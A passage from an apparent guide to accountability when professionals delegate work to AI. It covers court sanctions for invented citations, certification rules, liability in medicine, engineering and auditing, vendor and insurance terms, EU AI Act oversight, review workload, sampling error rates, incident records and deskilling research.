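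Oregon's *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* concerned a different duty. A local rule required the sponsoring lawyer to "meaningfully participate" in the case, and he conceded that he had not. The judge observed that this duty does not ordinarily include checking a colleague's citations (opinion in The Volokh Conspiracy, *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel*, 2026). But the court had already warned the sponsoring lawyer about his colleague's filings, and he had serious doubts of his own. He paid 15% of the other side's costs.

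| Case | Main penalty | Local counsel or firm |
|---|---|---|
| *Withers*, Mississippi, June 2026 | Drafters fined $2,500 and $3,500 and barred from the court for two years | Local counsel fined $1,000 each and removed from the case |
| *Couvrette*, Oregon, March 2026 | Drafter to pay 85% of $94,704 in fees and costs | Local counsel to pay 15%, or $14,206 |
| Delaware federal court, November 2026 | $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers | Local counsel in breach but not fined |
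| *Leiske v. Kidd*, Delaware, November 2026 | Signing partner fined $2,500 | Firm not penalised |

The lawyers who used the AI generally pay the most, while local counsel pay anywhere from nothing to thousands of dollars. The facts of the Delaware and Mississippi cases are similar enough that local counsel can't count on leniency. A lawyer who receives a brief an hour before the deadline should check its citations, ask for an extension or refuse to sign.

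Supervisors answer for work they delegate. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania considered a memorandum that a new lawyer had prepared for a senior lawyer in New York. The senior lawyer did not read the cases it cited, asked local counsel to sign and file it, and later fired the new lawyer. The judge found both the senior lawyer and local counsel in breach, and noted that the senior lawyer had not explained why she fired the new lawyer instead of using the mistake as a lesson.

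In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a partner relied on a paralegal's citation check and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself or rechecking the citations afterward. Brinsa reports that a junior lawyer also took part in the check. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) called the duty to verify "nondelegable" and wrote that relying on a paralegal could not satisfy it. A signatory can use helpers to find errors but remains answerable for any they miss.

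A firm's AI policy can shift blame from the firm to the individual. Under the Delaware court's rules, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances. The firm in *Leiske* had required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees, and Will accepted this as exceptional. The partner, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, paid the fine himself. In *Withers*, one drafter was a partner whose firm also required verification, and the judge treated her disregard of that policy as evidence of bad faith. The other drafter's firm had no policy, but the judge did not believe her claim that she had never heard of hallucinated cases. Two months after the hearing, she filed two more documents with invented authorities in a bankruptcy case.

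Clients are harmed too. The judge in *Withers* cancelled the trial, and both sides had to find new lawyers within 60 days. The defendant in *Farris* had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. The fines are small by comparison. Vaquill AI puts the median amount, including fee awards, at $3,000 among US decisions against lawyers that record a dollar figure.

### New certification rules

Some courts now require people to vouch explicitly for their filings. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require verification that cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* reports that Kai Scott, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, requires people to disclose their use of generative AI and certify their citations. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement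 on only the sanctioned firm.

The Fifth Circuit considered and rejected a general rule that would have required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its text. Many of the 13 public comments argued that existing rules already required accurate filings, and the court agreed. Later cases support that view in one respect, since judges have easily found powers to punish lawyers. Fletcher's lawyer was liable under a rule on conduct "unbecoming a member of the bar" and under the court's inherent power. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit used its rule on frivolous appeals, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*.

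A certificate might still prompt a lawyer to check before filing, and the power to punish afterwards does that less reliably. Florida's wording is the better model because it covers the citations regardless of who or what produced them. A judge learns little from disclosure of AI use now that the main legal databases include AI tools, and disclosure treats lawyers who used AI the same whether they checked every case or none.

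### Confidentiality and telling the client

Formal Opinion 512 requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer enters the client's information into a tool that learns from what users type. A standard paragraph in an engagement letter is not enough. The lawyer must also tell the client about AI use if the client asks, or if the AI's output will influence a significant decision in the case. A lawyer who bills by the hour can charge only for the time spent, so a faster draft lowers the client's bill.

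Clients can also damage their own legal position by using AI tools. In *From Signal to ChatGPT*, Stuhlmiller and Guarnera (2026) advise lawyers to warn clients that their exchanges with these tools may lack legal privilege and end up in evidence. A client who pastes a lawyer's advice into a chatbot to ask whether it is sound could be creating evidence for the other side. Brinsa describes a US Justice Department lawyer who also exposed sensitive material, uploading confidential files to a public AI platform, including two documents under a court's protective order and records containing employees' medical information.

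Other professions have different disclosure rules. Since September 2025, Texas has required doctors to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. The US engineering society's ethics board holds that engineers generally don't have to disclose their use of AI unless their contract requires it.

### Doctors, hospitals and developers

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice normally has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. The standard is what a reasonably competent doctor in that field would have done. Following or ignoring a model's advice doesn't by itself determine whether the doctor met that standard.

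Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that doctors who follow standard practice are usually safe from liability, even if the AI recommended something better, but risk liability if they follow unusual AI advice and the patient is harmed. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes the advice that could help most. This could change if using AI becomes part of standard care, because a doctor who ignored a sound warning would then have to explain why.

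US medical boards, which license doctors, take a position similar to that of the courts in the legal cases. The Federation of State Medical Boards said in a 2024 statement that physicians remain responsible for decisions they make with AI and should be able to explain why they followed or rejected its advice. They can do this in a short note in the medical record.

Hospitals can be liable for the negligence of their employees, but this is harder to claim when the doctor is an independent contractor, as many US doctors are. Hospitals also have their own duty to take reasonable care in choosing and maintaining equipment. A hospital that bought an AI scribe without testing its accuracy could therefore face a claim even if the doctor who used it had been careful.

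The developer may also answer for the work, depending partly on whether the software counts as a medical device. US law exempts decision-support software for health professionals if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from medical information, such as the patient's record or published guidelines, to support a professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. Tools aimed at patients don't qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) loosened its interpretation of the law in January 2026, when it revised its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. It now tolerates software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

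Under the exemption, a tool can reach doctors without FDA review because a doctor is supposed to review its output, which makes the doctor the main safeguard. But the dermatologists who deferred to wrong answers with citations that seemed to support them could all see the basis of the advice, so being able to review it is weak protection by itself.

In a Utah pilot announced in January 2026, a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each renewal. The pilot excludes painkillers, drugs for attention-deficit disorder and injections, and doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Doctronic said it had taken out malpractice insurance that covers the system. The arrangement suggests that a company can accept liability similar to a doctor's when a state allows it, at least for narrow and repetitive decisions.

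In the European Union, a new directive treats software as a product, so a person injured by defective software, such as a patient, can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury and some damage to property, but not purely financial loss, such as a client's loss from a lawsuit that failed because of an invented citation.

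### Engineers and auditors

A licensed engineer's seal on a drawing certifies that the engineer prepared the work or had responsible charge of it. Under the National Society of Professional Engineers' position statement on responsible charge, an engineer who only reviews documents after someone else has prepared them, and who took no part in developing the design, does not meet that standard.

The simplest way to delegate a design is to ask an agent for the complete work and then review it closely, but an engineer who does this may not have had responsible charge of it. The engineer needs to make the engineering decisions during the work, for example by setting the loads and supports, choosing between design options and approving each stage before the agent continues. State licensing laws vary, so an engineer should check the rules in the state where the project will be built.

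The society's Board of Ethical Review applied these ideas to AI in Case 24-2. An engineer whose mentor had retired used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and to produce design documents. The engineer checked the report thoroughly against journal articles but only skimmed the designs. The client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features, including some that local regulations required. The Board did not object to the use of AI itself. It found that the engineer's review of the designs fell short of responsible charge, and that putting the client's data into a public tool without permission breached confidentiality, even though the report was sound. The Board's opinions are advisory, but state licensing boards can suspend or revoke a licence.

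Most software developers and many manufacturing engineers have no professional licence and don't put a seal on their work. Their employer answers to customers through contracts and product liability, and the person who approved a faulty change usually faces a disciplinary meeting at most.

In auditing, both individuals and firms are responsible for the work. Under US standards, the engagement partner is responsible for the audit and for supervising the team, while the firm signs the report. In the UK, a named senior auditor signs on the firm's behalf. Regulators can penalise both the partner and the firm. Consultancy work by the same firms carries no comparable signature, so the remedy is usually commercial, such as a refund. Deloitte Australia agreed in October 2025 to refund part of a fee of about A$440,000 for a government report that contained invented references.

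### What vendors and insurers leave to the professional

A professional who pays for an AI error can rarely recover much from the company that made the model. In its standard terms of use, OpenAI tells people to check output before relying on it and limits its liability to $100 or the fees paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone on a $20 monthly plan could recover at most $240, less than a tenth of the median figure in the US court decisions. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but vendors' promises to cover legal claims usually apply to copyright, not wrong advice.

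Insurance may also leave some losses uncovered. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for other policies, including professional liability. Exclusions from professional liability cover matter more to lawyers, doctors and engineers, since general liability policies often exclude professional services anyway. Malpractice policies also commonly exclude fines and court sanctions. Before delegating client work, a firm should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers AI-assisted errors, and whether an employee's use of an unapproved tool would affect coverage.

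### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places some of the responsibility on developers and on the organisations that use their systems. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital could therefore breach the Act by asking a nurse to oversee such a system without the authority to overrule it.

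These duties do not apply yet. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage of patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Much professional work falls outside both groups. For instance, the Act lists systems that help judges research and interpret the law, but not those that help a solicitor write a brief.

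### Should the signatory answer for everything?

One side of the dispute holds that whoever signs a document must answer for all of it. In *Withers*, the judge quoted an earlier decision that the duty "cannot be outsourced to technology or delegated to co-counsel". Under this rule, a client or patient has one person to turn to and needn't work out whether a prompt, a model or a database caused the error. The signatory also chose to rely on the work and could have declined. If responsibility were spread among several people, each could assume that another had checked.

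The other side objects that this punishes people for errors they could not realistically have caught. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies technology and society, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because the human in an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact and protects the driver. A doctor may have to use the AI scribe her hospital bought, at a pace the hospital sets. She can't see its error rate or prevent an update. The developer can do both, but its contract makes her responsible for checking the scribe's output.

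American negligence law has a test much like the earlier rule for deciding when a check is worth making. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the expected harm it would prevent. By that test, a lawyer who skips a two-minute citation check is negligent. In an invented example, one AI-drafted medical note in 1,000 still contains a serious error after the doctor has read it, and each such error does $50,000 of harm. Replaying the 20-minute visit would cost $60 of the doctor's time and catch half of these errors, saving $25 on average, so by Hand's test she is right not to replay it. But if the developer could remove the same half from ten million notes, the saving would be $250 million, and even an expensive improvement would be worth making. The person best placed to prevent an error may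 therefore be someone other than the professional who signs the work.

The objection is weak for the lawyers in the 2026 cases. Checking the cited authorities would have exposed the false quotations in *Fletcher* and *Farris* and shown that cases cited in *Withers* were invented. The objection is much stronger for a clinician who misses an omission in a note that reads well, or for anyone whose vendor changes a model without notice.

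The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A client needs somebody to correct the error, and the signatory is the obvious person. Any punishment should depend on what the signatory could have found with reasonable effort, as it did for local counsel in Delaware. A signatory who has done everything reasonable should also be able to recover the cost from a vendor whose product was at fault. Current contracts mostly prevent this, and a professional body that wants fairer rules would do more good by challenging those terms than by weakening the duty to check.

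The table sets out the present position in general terms, and local rules may differ.

| Work | Who must check | Who signs | Who can be penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| US court filing | Every lawyer who signs, and supervisors for the work of juniors and staff | Lead counsel and often local counsel | Signatories, supervisors and sometimes the firm |
| English court filing | The barrister or solicitor who puts the material before the court | The barrister or solicitor responsible for the document | Those lawyers, with scrutiny of the leaders of their firm or chambers |
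| Diagnosis, treatment plan or visit note | The treating clinician | The treating clinician | The clinician, the hospital and sometimes the developer |
| Sealed engineering design | The engineer in responsible charge, throughout the work | The same engineer | The engineer and often the firm |
| Software without a licensed engineer | The developer and reviewer, under the employer's rules | Usually nobody | Mainly the company that supplies it |
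| Audit | The audit team and the engagement partner | The firm in the US, a named auditor for the firm in the UK | The partner and the firm |

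## Running supervision across a team or firm

A firm that may have to answer for its staff's work needs enough time to check it. Suppose a team's agents produce 40 outputs a day and each takes 12 minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take one person eight hours, leaving no time in a normal workday for breaks or corrections. If four outputs also need half an hour of repair each, the work takes ten hours.

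Naito writes the limit as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs, L is the review time each one needs and C is the time reviewers have. Nothing visibly breaks when a team exceeds the limit. With 60 outputs a day, the reviewer can skip a third of them or give each one eight minutes, and more errors escape either way. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average.

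The team can produce less, add reviewers or give each kind of work a different level of checking. A legal team might divide its 40 outputs like this:

| Work | Outputs a day | Check | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court filings and formal advice | 8 | All, 30 minutes each | 240 |
| Client letters and contract summaries | 12 | All, 10 minutes each | 120 |
| Internal notes | 20 | Four at random, 10 minutes each | 40 |
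| All | 40 | | 400 |

Filings now get two and a half times as much attention, and the reviewer has 80 minutes for corrections, but 16 internal notes go out unread every day. Huang and colleagues show that workers can gain from checking less than their institution would like, so the person who drafts a document shouldn't decide which row it belongs in.

Naito suggests setting the workload from a team's own records. For each kind of task, managers plot daily workload against missed errors and later reversals, then keep the workload safely below the point where errors start to rise. He would cap the hours spent reviewing and carry unfinished work over to the next day. Managers can then see the backlog, whereas they can't see a reviewer reading faster to keep up. If 45 outputs arrive each day and the reviewer finishes 40, the queue reaches 100 after four working weeks.

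### Do better models remove the limit?

Naito argues that somebody still has to look for errors even when a more accurate model makes fewer of them. He divides review into three steps, which are (1) working out whether a passage states a fact, an inference or an opinion, (2) judging it, and (3) acting on the result. Greater accuracy mainly shortens the judging, largely because reviewers check less when errors are rare. A better model can also lead people to produce more, which creates more follow-up work.

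He is equally doubtful about hiring, because a firm adds reviewers steadily while the volume of AI output can compound. If volume grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers keeps up with only 2.6 years of growth (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). AI checkers don't solve the problem either, because a person who relies on one is approving work that nobody accountable has reviewed.

This argument is strongest for patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit as much as they like. Naito exempts institutions that control their own caseload, as well as work that a program can verify. Most firms can decide how much their agents produce, so they can keep within the limit. Naito describes the formula as an untested hypothesis about how institutions behave.

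Automated checks can help a good deal. If a program handles five of the 12 minutes of work, for example by looking up citations, the 40 outputs need 280 minutes instead of 480. By Naito's own calculation, a permanent 95% cut in the load would postpone the problem by 11.4 years at 30% growth, which is longer than most firms plan ahead. A firm can also test an AI checker with seeded errors instead of trusting it blindly.

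Sampling helps even more as volume grows, because the sample size needed to estimate an error rate hardly depends on the volume. A random sample of 300 is as informative about 100,000 outputs as about 10,000. But sampling only measures the errors in the unread work and doesn't correct them. An error rate of 1% means 100 bad outputs in 10,000 and 1,000 in 100,000, and Naito is right that the absolute number is what matters when each failure does serious harm.

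### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the result supports an error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. The general shortcut is

upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of outputs checked

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. One error in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. A program should pick the sample, because staff may pick tidy or convenient examples.

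The rule assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer catches only 40% of seeded errors, the limit rises from 1% to 3 ÷ (300 × 0.4), or 2.5%.

Reviewing a sample can't rule out a rare catastrophic error, even if the reviewer misses nothing. If one output in 10,000 contains a fatal dose, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. To support a claim that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, the team would have to check 30,000 outputs and find no fatal doses. A team that produces 40 outputs a day would have to check every one for three years. For errors like these, the firm needs an check on every output, such as a program that blocks any dose above the maximum for that drug and patient.

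The sample also covers only one task and one version of the model. An update can fix old errors and introduce new ones, so the team has to restart the count. After 50 clean outputs from the new version, the limit is still 6%. At four notes a day, the legal team above would take 15 weeks to reach 300. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026, so a team using it might never finish a count.

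After an update, the team can finish its sample sooner by reading all 20 notes each day, which takes 15 working days. It can also rerun old tasks with known answers, and may learn within an afternoon that the new version does worse. A good result is less informative, because old tasks test only for problems somebody has already thought of. If the vendor lets customers stay on a fixed version, the team can finish its sample before switching. The team needs to count answers from a fallback model separately.

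### Which layer failed

The correspondence that Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released about Deloitte's partly refunded report lets readers trace the failure through each layer. The department hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the system behind its rules for welfare recipients, and agreed that the firm could use AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte's staff also used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, which the firm later confirmed had probably contributed to the errors.

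The first layer to fail was therefore the limit on what the tool could be used for. The source check failed next. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, and a search for the titles would have exposed them. The firm's internal review should then have caught the errors the drafters missed. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

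Deloitte had also broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use, so the client could not act as a last check on the AI's work. The errors came to light seven weeks after the report's date, when a journalist passed on an academic's concerns. Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a review of the whole document. The firm corrected the references and the case summary but stood by the report's findings. It refunded just over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's value, according to figures in CFO Dive.

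Sullivan & Cromwell, a large US law firm, filed an emergency motion containing invented citations in April 2026 and apologised to the New York bankruptcy court in a letter, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026). The firm's lawyers must complete two training modules, with the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything", before they can use AI tools. Whoever prepared the motion did not follow the firm's AI policy, and the second layer of review, a separate check of citations, missed the invented ones, which opposing lawyers then found. The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reported 42 inaccuracies, some of which came from manual mistakes.

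The firm then rechecked everything else it had filed in the case. It found no more AI errors but several ordinary ones, such as wrong paragraph references. The firm's review was probably missing human mistakes too, and the AI errors made this weakness easier to notice.

Both firms had sensible rules, but a document could still go out when nobody had followed them. More training would not have fixed this at Sullivan & Cromwell, where training was already compulsory. A firm could instead have its system hold each document until a named person records that they have opened every cited source. People can sign off without opening the sources, so somebody should recheck a few sign-offs at random.

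Outsiders have also found errors at other large firms. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after organisations including UBS and the NHS disputed its claims about them. *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July PwC became the last of the Big Four accounting firms to be caught this way, over Middle East reports with fake footnotes. *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) reports an allegation of up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies. These cases don't show how often such errors occur, and they all involve published work, which outsiders can check. Errors in a confidential memo may never be found unless the firm looks for them.

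### Records worth keeping

A judge's questions after a failure are a good guide to what a firm should record beforehand. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, ordered the partner who had signed the faulty Delaware brief to explain who had entered the prompts and how the output got into the brief. She also asked what instructions the paralegal had received, which tools the checkers had used, and whether the paralegal's corrections had reached the final version. That last question is easy to overlook, but the wrong draft can still go out after a checker has found an error.

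In a New York appeal reported by Minnesota Lawyer (2026), a lawyer who had filed nonexistent citations could not remember which AI tool he had used. Without a log of AI use, his firm could not have identified what other work he had done with that tool.

| Record | Why the firm needs it |
|---|---|
| Model, version, date and any fallback | To find other work from the same model and restart the sampling count |
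| Task, prompts and who wrote them | To see whether the brief caused the error |
| Files and sources the model received | To tell an invention from a misreading |
| Who checked which claims, and against what | To find checks that nobody made |
| Final version and the corrections in it | To confirm that the corrections reached the client |

Keeping these records also takes review time. At a minute per output, the team of 40 loses 40 minutes a day. Software can fill in most of the table, leaving the reviewer to record only what they checked. The logs will contain client information, so the firm has to protect them as carefully as its client files.

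### Reporting incidents and stopping

Staff should report the errors they catch as well as those that reach a client. But a fall in reports may only mean that tired reviewers are catching fewer of them, so the firm also needs to regularly test reviewers with deliberately planted errors to find out whether the work has improved or the reviewing has got worse.

After an incident, the firm should use its records to find and recheck similar work, as Sullivan & Cromwell did with its other filings. Someone who did not write the document should correct it, starting from the sources. In *Leiske*, the first correction kept the false descriptions of the law, and the opposing side had to point this out. The firm should also tell the client what caused the error. Deloitte blamed AI tools in a letter to Australia's finance department, but had not told the department that hired it.

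It is easier to stop using a tool if the firm has agreed on the conditions in advance. A team could stop delegating a task when:

- an error capable of serious harm gets past review
- the model changes without warning
- the review queue exceeds two days' work
- reviewers miss more than half of the seeded errors
- a sample of 300 contains seven or more errors

The last rule suits a task where the firm can tolerate an error rate of 1%. At that rate, 300 outputs contain three errors on average, and the chance of seven or more is about 3%. If the true error rate is 3%, the rule stops the task about 80% of the time. The other thresholds are judgements that each firm should adjust to the harm an error could cause.

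A firm can stop using a tool for one task and keep using it for others. Deloitte, for example, could have banned AI for citations and still used it to analyse code. Any reviewer should be able to stop a task without asking the manager whose deadline depends on it. Before restarting, the team needs to know what caused the problem and check a fresh sample of the work.

### Who will review the work in ten years?

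A firm can add reviewers only if people still learn to do the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, before and after their four Polish centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the system was introduced and 22.4% after.

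The 95% confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study was observational, and the centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period. Heavier workloads or different patients could account for some of the drop. The result is worrying, but it is far from proof that AI erodes expert skill.

In one randomised trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior developers learn an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and was not significantly faster. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write everything. But they chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better learners. The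 quiz also measured what people learned in a single session, which may not predict their skill a year later.

Other research found that people learned from AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers as their company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Productivity rose by about 15% on average, and by much more among new staff. Workers who had used the assistant kept some of their gains when it went offline, which suggests that they had learned better methods. They still handled every conversation themselves and saw how each customer reacted, whereas a junior lawyer who receives a finished memo gets much less practice.

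The design of the tool also affects how much people learn. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey maths practice with or without AI. Students with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice, but on a later exam without AI they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Secondary-school maths is very different from professional training, but the finding is consistent with the results for developers.

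None of these studies followed juniors until they became supervisors, so the long-term effect on their reviewing is unknown. The risk is still serious enough to justify some practice without the model, since experience was one of the few things that helped radiologists resist wrong advice. A firm might have juniors do one task in ten by hand, and write their own answer to several others before opening the model's draft. The firm can also use the work done by hand to measure how often people make mistakes on the same task, which it needs to know before judging whether the model's error rate is acceptable.

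Seeded errors can also help with training. A junior who finds two of five errors planted in a draft can go through the other three with a senior colleague the same day. Juniors rarely get that lesson from ordinary review. These sessions take up part of the senior colleague's eight-hour day, so the firm should count that time when deciding how many outputs a day the team can handle.
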